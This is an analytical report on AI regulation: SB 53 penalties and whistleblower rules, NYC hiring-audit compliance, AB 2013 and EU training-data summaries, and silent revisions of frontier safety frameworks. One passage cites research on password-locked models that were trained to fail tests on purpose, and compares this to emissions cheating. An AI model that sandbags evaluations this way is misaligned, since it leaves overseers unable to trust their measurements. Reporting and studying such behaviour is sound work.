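Local Law 144's fines are small individually, but they add up because each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation. An employer that used one such tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each of the other 364. Missing notices count separately. If an employer failed to notify 10,000 candidates, and a tribunal treated each failure as a violation, the maximum would be roughly $15 million.

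To compare the laws, suppose the $20 billion developer gains $5 million by skipping a required risk assessment and releasing its model sooner, and the employer saves $20,000 by not commissioning an audit.

| Law | Assumed gain | Maximum penalty | Probability of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $5 million | $1 million | None is high enough |
| AI Act | $5 million | $600 million | More than about 0.8% |
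| Local Law 144, one year of use | $20,000 | $546,500 | More than about 3.7% |

On these assumptions, SB 53's fine would not deter the developer even if the developer were certain to pay it. But the total fine depends on how a court counts violations. Local Law 144 makes each day of use a new violation, while SB 53 has no such rule. If the attorney general could prove ten violations and win the maximum for each, the $10 million total would deter the developer if the chance of paying were above 50%.

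The maximum fines also make the AI Act look stronger than it is, because the Commission must consider the seriousness and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. If the developer expected a fine of $6 million, or 1% of the maximum, the probability would have to exceed 83%.

Local Law 144's small fines might deter employers because an audit costs little compared with a year of penalties. But an employer may worry less about the cost of an audit than about publishing a result that invites discrimination lawsuits. If not publishing were worth $300,000 to an employer, the probability of having to pay a year of penalties would have to exceed about 55% for the fines to deter it.

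The Commission can also act against the model itself, which may frighten a company more than a fine. Article 93 allows it to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the 2026 regulation allows it to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach. If the $20 billion developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe from one model, about 55 days off that market would cost it revenue equal to the largest possible fine.

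### Pressure beyond the fine

A company that breaks a safety law may lose more than the fine. Customers may leave, investors may sue if the company misled them, and its own researchers may quit or talk to the authorities. If these losses are large, the calculation above makes SB 53 look weaker than it is.

They wouldn't have to be very large. If the gain is still $5 million and there is a 10% chance that the breach becomes public and the company pays the full fine, exposure would have to cost more than $50 million in total to deter the company. The fine is $1 million, so the other losses would have to exceed $49 million, about 0.25% of the developer's yearly revenue. Losing a few big business customers could plausibly cost that much.

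But this works only for breaches that outsiders learn about. California's public records law doesn't cover the incident reports that developers file under SB 53, and the state's yearly summaries will be anonymous. That confidentiality may encourage companies to report honestly, but it also protects them from losing customers over what they report. Even before SB 53, customers could leave a company that broke a voluntary promise, so an estimate of the law's effect should count only the pressure that the law adds, for instance by forcing a company to publish something it would have kept private.

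Liability for false statements adds less to enforcement than one might expect. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. But the same $1 million cap applies, and the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Investors or consumers might win more by suing under other laws when a company's conduct doesn't match its published framework. A company that fears such lawsuits can follow its framework more carefully or publish statements too vague to prove false.

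### Whistleblowers under SB 53

Whistleblowers could matter more than the fine, because they can reveal breaches that would otherwise stay hidden. Their protection depends on what they report and whom they work for.

If a developer skips a safety test that it promised in its framework, any employee who reports this to the authorities is legally protected, according to the Institute for Law & AI. SB 53 makes breaking the framework a violation, and California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report violations. If the developer runs every promised test but an engineer still thinks the model could help someone build a biological weapon, SB 53 protects her for reporting it only if she is a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether that includes everyone who works on information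 security or only a small safety team.

She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and comes from a catastrophic risk. The law's casualty threshold is more than 50 people in a single incident, so a danger to 40 people would not qualify, however likely it was.

Contractors have neither form of protection, even though frontier companies often hire them to test models. The enacted text of SB 53 mentions only employees, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists contractors among the people the law protects. Early drafts covered contractors and board members, but lawmakers narrowed the bill in early September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity.

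Under the final version, covered employees may report a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, so they don't have to wait for the catastrophe. The San Francisco Public Press therefore went too far when it criticised this version for mostly protecting people only after someone had been hurt. The requirement of death or injury appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine who counts as a covered employee.

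The remedies are a more serious weakness. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, an insignificant amount for a large developer. The employee can sue, ask a court to stop the retaliation and recover legal fees if she wins. The final law also kept the July draft's heavy burden of proof on the company. The Institute for Law & AI thinks she could also win damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the remedies as ambiguous and predicts long, expensive litigation.

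Even if the law protects an employee well, her report may not lead to any action. The attorney general can sue if she reveals that the company broke a promise, but has no clear mandate to intervene if she reveals a dangerous model at a company that has broken no law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make that company change anything.

### Binding a company to its own plan

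SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and secures model weights. But the law sets no minimum level of safety.

This does make some promises enforceable. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, writes that it will not release a model until an outside team has tested whether the model can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. Before SB 53, breaking that promise might only have embarrassed Tarn. Now, if Tarn releases the model without the test, the attorney general only has to prove that Tarn made the promise and broke it. She doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that a sensible company would have tested it.

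Suppose a rival writes that it "will consider appropriate testing in light of the circumstances". The rival could release the same model with almost no testing and still be hard to sue. Tarn has taken on more legal risk by being more careful, so its lawyers have a reason to suggest the rival's wording next year. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could even declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant.

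A company can also withdraw a promise. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The text doesn't require the justification to be good, or the company to publish the change before it takes effect. Tarn could apparently drop its hospital test on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the revised framework on 30 March.

The size of the penalty partly determines how strongly the law encourages companies to promise less. A fine capped at $1 million gives a large developer little reason, by itself, to weaken a specific promise. Raising the cap to $100 million would give companies a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a stronger reason to make fewer of them. Higher fines therefore work better if the law also sets a minimum for what companies must promise.

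The case for letting companies write their own plans is that they understand their models better than legislators do, and that a fixed test might soon be obsolete. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends SB 53 on roughly these grounds, describing an approach in which companies design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. That is reasonable for a technology that changes this quickly, but SB 53 provides much more for disclosure than for verification, since it includes no audits or inspections.

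Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that disclosure changes conduct only when combined with enforcement mechanisms and performance standards. It points out that financial disclosure rules did not prevent the 2008 crash. But banks might have behaved even worse without those rules, so the crash doesn't show that disclosure had no effect. Publication could still restrain a developer that expects researchers to compare its framework with its rivals' and ask why it dropped a test.

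The AI Act reduces developers' incentive to promise less by imposing duties that don't depend on their own plans. The developer of a systemic-risk model has to assess and mitigate those risks even if it commits to very little in its framework. But the Commission may have to show that the developer's measures were inadequate, which is harder than proving it broke a promise.

The Act also offers a way to combine the two approaches. If a company offers measures to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make them legally binding under Article 93. The company can use what it knows about its own model to design the measures, but the Commission can reject a weak offer and demand something else.

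## Counting who complies with disclosure laws

Anyone can look for the documents that a disclosure law orders companies to publish. To count how many companies comply, an investigator first has to list the companies that the law covers and define what counts as a disclosure. At least two people should then read the documents found, since they may disagree about which ones qualify. The investigator also has to decide what to conclude about a company that has published nothing, and that decision can change the result several-fold.

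### Searching for audits in New York City

Local Law 144 binds employers that use hiring algorithms, not the developers. It has been in force since 2023, long enough for researchers to count compliance more than once.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 for the bias audits and candidate notices that the law requires. No official list of covered employers existed, so the researchers started with companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, added large internship providers and employers already known to have published audits, removed those far from New York, and drew the 391 at random from those that remained. The sample therefore leaned towards professional jobs.

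Each student had an hour of training and spent up to 30 minutes on an employer, as a determined job seeker might. In the first round, two students searched for each employer's documents. The researchers told them to save anything that might qualify, then checked the saved documents themselves. Only 31% of the documents students marked as possible audits were audits. The others included diversity reports, privacy notices and financial audits. The team also emailed the employers and received 26 replies, which turned up two audits that the search had missed.

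The study found 18 audits and 13 notices, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

Some of the 95% of employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and each employer decides whether the rules cover its own use.

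Outsiders cannot treat a missing disclosure as a breach, because they don't know whether the law covers the employer. Wright and colleagues call this problem *null compliance*. An employer that published nothing might not use a tool the law covers, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law didn't apply. It might still be looking for an auditor. It might have paid for an audit and hidden the result, emailed its notices to candidates, or posted the documents where the students didn't find them. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

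The count is still compatible with a range of compliance rates, because the rate depends on how many of the 267 employers with New York jobs the law covered. If it covered 10% of them, or about 27, including all 14 that published audits, the compliance rate would be 52%. If it covered 80%, or about 214, again including those 14, the rate would be 7%. If it covered only the 14, the rate would be 100%.

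| Assumed share covered | Employers covered | Published an audit | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 14 | 52% |
| 80% | 214 | 14 | 7% |

Even these figures rest on two uncertain assumptions, that the students found every audit and that only covered employers published one. If the students found only half of the audits, the rate in the 80% case would double to 13%. And one employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was outside the law. The main problem is that the number of covered employers is unknown, and more searching for audits would not fix that. To count them, someone would have to find out how employers use their software, probably by questioning them under legal powers that researchers lack.

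A count of documents can also miss an effect of the law. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. It had no audit to publish, so in the count it looked like a company that had ignored the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers consider whether they need the tools at all. That is plausible, but they had little evidence beyond statements like this employer's. Whether hiring became fairer depends on how biased the human recruiters were.

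### What the published audits contained

The audits report an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If software advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, although 0.8 isn't a legal limit.

Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. One employer had taken down an audit with two low results before the students began their search. The tools in the published audits may have been as fair as their ratios suggest, but if employers with bad results tend not to publish them, the published audits make hiring software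 look fairer than it is.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits, from 44 reports published up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This result conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and is included in the 53% if even one of them is low.

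More seriously, Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios could establish little, because in 83% of the audits some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants left the question about sex blank. If all 50 were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would fall to 45 in 150, or 30%, and the ratio to 0.6. When the researchers assumed a worst case like this for each group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, but even if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

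Some audits had almost no connection to real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little historical data, and at least one audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function. An investigator who only counted documents would still record the employer as having published an audit.

The researchers also learned to save copies of the audits they found, because some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The team could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The missing reports may mean that employers broke the yearly requirement, but some may have stopped using the tool.

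### The city's own count

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases.

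The 17 were unproven potential problems, and one company may have had several, so these numbers don't give a rate of non-compliance. They show how much a count can depend on who does the review. The department did not use its formal workbook for judging violations or consult the city's technology office. A research team would normally write its rules down, have two people apply them separately and report how often they agreed.

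The Comptroller also tested the complaints system that the department relied on to learn of breaches. Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in mid-2025.

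The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could help most, because an official who watches a recruiter use the software can judge whether the law covers it. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. If that study records which employers use the tools, it could help establish how many employers the disclosure law covers, the missing number needed to calculate a compliance rate.

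In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the audit's "significant enforcement gaps" in its advice on AI employment laws. It also described an Illinois law, in force since January, that requires notices about AI and prohibits employers from using AI to discriminate. New York's audit law does not include that prohibition.

### What developers published in California

Laws on training data bind the developers themselves, and it is usually more obvious whom they cover. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that offer generative AI to the public there, which clearly includes the maker of ChatGPT. If such a company published nothing, an outsider could reasonably suspect a breach, but it is harder to decide what should count as a disclosure.

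AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of the data used to train a system. The summary must cover twelve subjects, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The law does not specify how detailed the summary must be.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's public systems together in a few short paragraphs. It lists broad sources, such as "publicly available data" and data from partners, and gives the amount as trillions of tokens (the pieces of text or other material that a model processes). Some of the data "may be protected by copyright", and some "may include personal information".

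A reader who accepted any mention of a subject could give OpenAI twelve out of twelve. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, concluded that OpenAI's statement touches on every category. A stricter reader who wanted a definite answer to each question would probably mark down the broad description of sources, the three answers that use "may" (on copyright, personal information and aggregate consumer information), and the failure to say plainly whether OpenAI bought or licensed data. The score would then be seven out of twelve. Both readers could defend their scores, so anyone who reports a compliance rate for AB 2013 needs to publish the scoring rules with it.

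Anthropic's statement follows the law's list item by item and gives more explanation. For instance, Anthropic explains that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, a program that copies pages automatically. Google published one brief statement for generative AI services from Search to YouTube. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the three statements and judged Anthropic's the most detailed, but found none specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. According to Goodwin, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named any dataset.

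These statements may well satisfy the law and still be useless to the people it was meant to help. A legislative committee had argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data went into AI products. A customer comparing ChatGPT and Claude would learn from the two statements that both companies used public, private, user and synthetic data, which would not help them choose. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the bill's amendments. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets, legislators reduced the requirement from "a description" of the data to a high-level summary, and later let developers give the number of data points as a general range.

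Even finding the statements is hard, because the state has no standard place for them. In mid-January 2026, Goodwin noted a lack of published documentation from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. But the *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) from Inflection AI, a smaller developer, is dated 22 December. Goodwin's lawyers had probably missed it, much as the Cornell students missed some audits.

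Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AB 2013 in a suit filed in late December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its property without compensation and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. xAI appealed, and the parties were still filing briefs that summer.

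No court has yet said how much detail AB 2013 requires in a high-level summary. If a few paragraphs like OpenAI's are enough, it is hard to see which trade secrets the law would destroy, but if the law requires as much as xAI fears in its lawsuit, OpenAI's statement probably falls short. Until a court decides, saying that a company complied with AB 2013 will mean little more than that it posted something.

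### Grading summaries in the European Union

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model. Developers must follow a standard form, which the Commission describes as a "common minimal baseline" in *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its fields include the size of the training data, the names of large public datasets, the names of crawlers and the most relevant internet domains they visited.

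Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, divided the form into 242 items. They scored each item as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and gave important items more weight. They used these scores to calculate a transparency grade, based on whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, based on whether readers could access and understand it.

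A January 2026 search for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI found none. A wider search then found five documents to grade.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

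Microsoft had not labelled its document as the summary the Act requires, but the researchers graded it because it closely resembled the form. Microsoft had answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

The grades measure quality, not compliance. The researchers counted optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward developers that volunteered more. They also skipped fields that did not apply, so they graded Bria AI, which reported using only licensed data, on fewer fields. One researcher scored each document, and a second checked the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two people scoring separately, because the second researcher already knew the first one's scores.

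The January finding is now out of date. By August 2026, the same research group had assessed 39 summaries and listed 20 as missing, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. If its list of covered models was complete, about two-thirds had a summary. A company cannot easily hide that it has released a model, so the group could identify which summaries were missing, which nobody could do in New York.

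OpenAI's first summaries for two of its models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2, are dated 29 and 30 July 2026, days before fines became possible. The timing suggests the threat of fines mattered more to OpenAI than the duty, which had begun a year earlier.

The summaries did not improve as their number grew. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running table of grades, lists a D+ on both measures for DeepSeek-V4 and grades of C and D+ for several ByteDance models. In August the group reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form has a field for them.

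OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) fills seven pages and is far more informative than the company's California statement. It names the web archive Common Crawl as a source and GPTBot as OpenAI's crawler, and lists three earlier models that generated synthetic data. The same company wrote both documents, so the difference probably comes from the EU form's more specific questions. But OpenAI listed only kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources", where the form calls for the most relevant domain names.

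A photographer with a portfolio website could use this summary to block GPTBot from now on, but she could not learn from it whether OpenAI had already trained on her pictures. She would need to know that before asking for payment or going to court.

She also could not check whether the summary was accurate. OpenAI wrote in its California statement that it began collecting data in about 2018, but in its EU summary it wrote that the collection of crawled data began in about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, OpenAI may have counted pages that someone else had crawled earlier. But an outsider cannot confirm this from the two documents, both of which count as disclosures.

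### Three fallacies, and a defence of disclosure

Shen and colleagues argue that legislators who write data disclosure laws make three mistakes. One is the *specification gap*, the difference between what a law requires companies to disclose and what they would need to disclose for the law to achieve its purpose. A photographer who wants to find out whether a developer trained on her work needs a way to search the training data for it. No current law gives her one, and a general description of the data is not a substitute.

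The *enforcement gap* arises when legislators require disclosures without giving anyone the means to check them. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure with American food labels, which inspired many AI disclosure proposals. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this testing. Training data is harder to check than food, because someone with only the finished model usually cannot work out all the data used to train it. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, and Shen and colleagues expect the state to rely on a general consumer law with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer might prefer that risk to publishing an admission that copyright holders could use against it.

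Even accurate disclosures may not change what companies do, which Shen and colleagues call the *impact gap*. For a disclosure to put pressure on a company, readers have to understand it and have an alternative to switch to. If every capable model was trained on copyrighted text, a customer who objects cannot punish one developer by switching to another. Companies can also respond by changing the disclosure instead of the practice. After the US required labels to declare sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, since a company was less likely to be penalised for reporting too much than too little.

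Defenders of disclosure can reply that the first two gaps are reasons to write and enforce these laws better. The EU form already produces more information than California's open-ended duty, and regulators could insist that developers fill in the field for domain names. Shen and colleagues would largely agree, since they recommend standard forms, a clear purpose for each disclosure and an agency with the resources to enforce disclosure.

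The impact gap is a harder problem, but customers don't have to read the documents themselves. Researchers, journalists and lawyers can read them and pass on what matters, as Blankvoort and colleagues did with their grades. Blankvoort's team asked four developers to discuss the results, and only the Apertus team replied before publication. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary. This success is small because Apertus already had the best grades, and the developers with the most to hide have less reason to cooperate.

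The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the xAI case, argues that the public has an interest in knowing how these systems work. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute writes that large technology companies control information about how they build their systems and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. The argument supports giving states the power to require disclosure, but it doesn't show that a statement as general as OpenAI's breaks the monopoly.

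Companies' resistance to disclosure rules is better evidence that disclosure can matter. In December 2025, a lawyer for OpenAI urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in a model's training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). That requirement would give the photographer the answer she needs. OpenAI may have been worried partly about the cost of answering millions of requests, but it was also defending copyright lawsuits, and a specific answer would help the plaintiffs much more than the general summary AB 2013 required.

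## Telling changed documents from changed practice

A developer can publish everything a disclosure law requires and go on working as before, while another might change its work a great deal and publish very little. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know how a law can change a company's documents without changing its work, and what evidence would reveal this.

### How a law can change only the paperwork

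In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. A school without the usual plans and committees looks badly run, even if it teaches well. When following the structures would get in the way of the work, organisations keep the structures but don't let them govern the work, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. These organisations also avoid inspecting the work closely, since an inspection might show that it doesn't match the plans.

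Suppose a law requires Tarn, the invented developer, to have a safety officer review each new model. Tarn hires one, and she writes careful reviews. But the head of product sets each release date before her review begins and never reads her findings. Tarn therefore releases the same models on the same dates as it would have without the officer or her reviews.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which prohibited discrimination but did not make clear how employers should comply. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these changed who got hired and promoted, while others mainly made the employer look fair. *Symbolic compliance* means adopting the documents and offices a law calls for without changing the work they are meant to govern. It can be hard to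 recognise from outside. It also may not last, because a safety officer hired for show may take the job seriously.

Edelman and her colleagues also examined federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated such structures as a sign that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether the structures worked. Employers had in effect helped define what the law required of them. The same could happen with AI if courts accept a framework, a safety committee and test reports as proof that a developer manages its risks well.

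A company can also change its actual work in a way that defeats the law's purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this *avoision*, a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion". Conduct counts as avoision if it obeys the letter of a law, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the company. In one of the paper's examples, a developer trains a model above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations, uses it to teach a smaller model below the threshold (a technique called distillation), and releases only the smaller one. The smaller model might be nearly as capable, but the developer could argue that the Act's heavier duties don't apply to it.

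The plan could fail, because the European Commission can designate a model as risky whatever its size. Yew and colleagues were predicting what companies might do, and they found little documentation of avoision under the Act, which was still new. If avoision does happen, the developer's documents may all be accurate, so an investigator would have to look at the models, for instance by checking whether many fall just below the threshold.

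### Evidence of practice, from weak to strong

Evidence is generally stronger the closer it comes to what the models do, and the more it would cost a company to fake.

| Evidence, weakest first | What outsiders can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | The current version, and older ones if someone saved them | Whether anyone follows it |
| Named staff and procedures | Job titles, committees, steps for approving a model | Whether the staff have ever stopped a release |
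| Tests run | Results that the developer or an outside tester publishes | Tests that the developer skipped or left out |
| Releases delayed or changed | Release dates, limits on who may use a model | The reason for a delay |
| Measured model behaviour | How released models respond to researchers' tests | Models that the company uses only internally |

A changed document is weak evidence of changed practice because a company can rewrite the text without changing anything else. Outsiders can't even be sure they have the right text. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework file with a different one under the same web address or version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but in early 2025 Meta had narrowed its framework's coverage from models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones to only those that exceed them.

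Hiring staff costs money, so it is somewhat better evidence of changed practice than a document is, but the employers Edelman studied also paid for the offices they created. A job title shows little about how much power its holder has. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a Safety Advisory Group reviews risks and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it.

Test results give outsiders more direct evidence of a developer's practice, especially if someone other than the developer ran the tests. On a page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among its outside evaluators. Outsiders can sometimes also tell when a report is missing. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had promised in its framework to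 share evaluation results. But even a thorough test doesn't change a developer's practice if no result could have stopped the release.

Delaying or restricting a release can cost a company revenue, so it is good evidence that someone took a danger seriously. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected partners doing defensive security work and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Outsiders can see a restriction like that, but they rely on the company for the reason. A company might say it delayed a model for safety when the model was unfinished.

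The behaviour of the models is the strongest evidence of the five. To check whether developers had begun blocking help with biological weapons, researchers could put the same dangerous requests to older and newer models and count the refusals. They would need to have tested the older models while those were still available. A developer could also cheat on these tests. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to perform badly on a test unless the prompt contained a password, and compare this to Volkswagen's cars, which reduced their emissions during testing.

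A framework can make such checks easier or harder. Until June 2026, xAI's framework required its models to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark. That was a lenient standard, but anyone with access to a model could have checked whether it met the standard. According to Zhu, the June version replaced the number with unspecified "risk acceptance criteria", which no outsider can test.

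### How much the frameworks promise

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks after promising to do so at the Seoul summit. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. A company scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% if it met the highest standard. Tentative wording such as "we may" earned a lower score than "we will".

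Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. The researchers infer that companies could promise much more than they do.

That is convincing for the way companies organise their decisions, where the median score was 20% and combining the companies' best practices would earn 75%. Banks have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and AI companies could copy them. It is less convincing elsewhere. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five leading developers, and a company that is nowhere near building a dangerous model can easily make a strict promise about one.

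The scores also measure only what companies wrote, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a careless one with a good drafting team could score well. Some of the scored texts are also out of date, because Anthropic and others have since revised their frameworks. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the companies manage risks badly, but good evidence that outsiders have few published commitments to hold them to.

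Vague wording is much of the reason. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Suppose Tarn writes that it "may consider pausing if a model poses a severe risk". It could then continue developing such a model without breaking its promise. Changing "may" to "will" would help only slightly, because an investigator would still have to prove that the risk was "severe", a word Tarn never defined, and that nobody at Tarn had considered a pause. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A 2026 complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model also involved disputed wording.

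Companies sometimes make their wording vaguer when they revise a framework. In one version, Google DeepMind wrote that it "will" update its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough. In the next, it wrote that it "may" do so "if deemed necessary".

### Counting changes that developers did not announce

A *silent revision* is a material change to a safety framework that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. To measure how common these are, Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers, nine related documents, and any explanations the developers had published of their revisions, such as changelogs or blog posts. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve of their revisions, producing 710 entries.

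A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose or what must follow from a result. Correcting a typing error did not count. Each material change was then classified as announced, partly announced or silent, depending on what someone who read only the developer's account would learn about it.

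| Developer | Change | Developer's account | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | For models at "high" risk, "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations" | States the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discussions of how to improve the framework went from every six months to at least every twelve | Mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI | A promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing became optional | Does not mention it | Silent |

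The *silent revision rate* comes in two forms:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

where *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number that were silent and *P* the number that the developer partly announced. xAI had published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rate covers the other eight, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The strict rate is therefore 252/392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118/392, or 30%.

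The strict rate suits a reader checking whether a particular promise still stands, because after a partial announcement she still has to compare the two versions herself. The lenient rate is fairer to a company that at least told readers where to look. Both rates depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

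Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to more than 14,000 words, yet by the strict measure it did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes. A *redline*, a marked-up copy showing every edit, works better. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the February 2026 revision, which was its largest. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history did not identify two of them by the strict measure. Zhu recommends that the law require developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

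#### Whether the promises got weaker

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The 306 exclude 173 new commitments, so the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall. If each new commitment counted as a strengthening, the share of weakenings would fall to about 48%. Counting them this way is probably too generous, since a company can add many small promises while dropping an important one. The study also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another. Without those mixed cases, the share falls from 75% to 70%.

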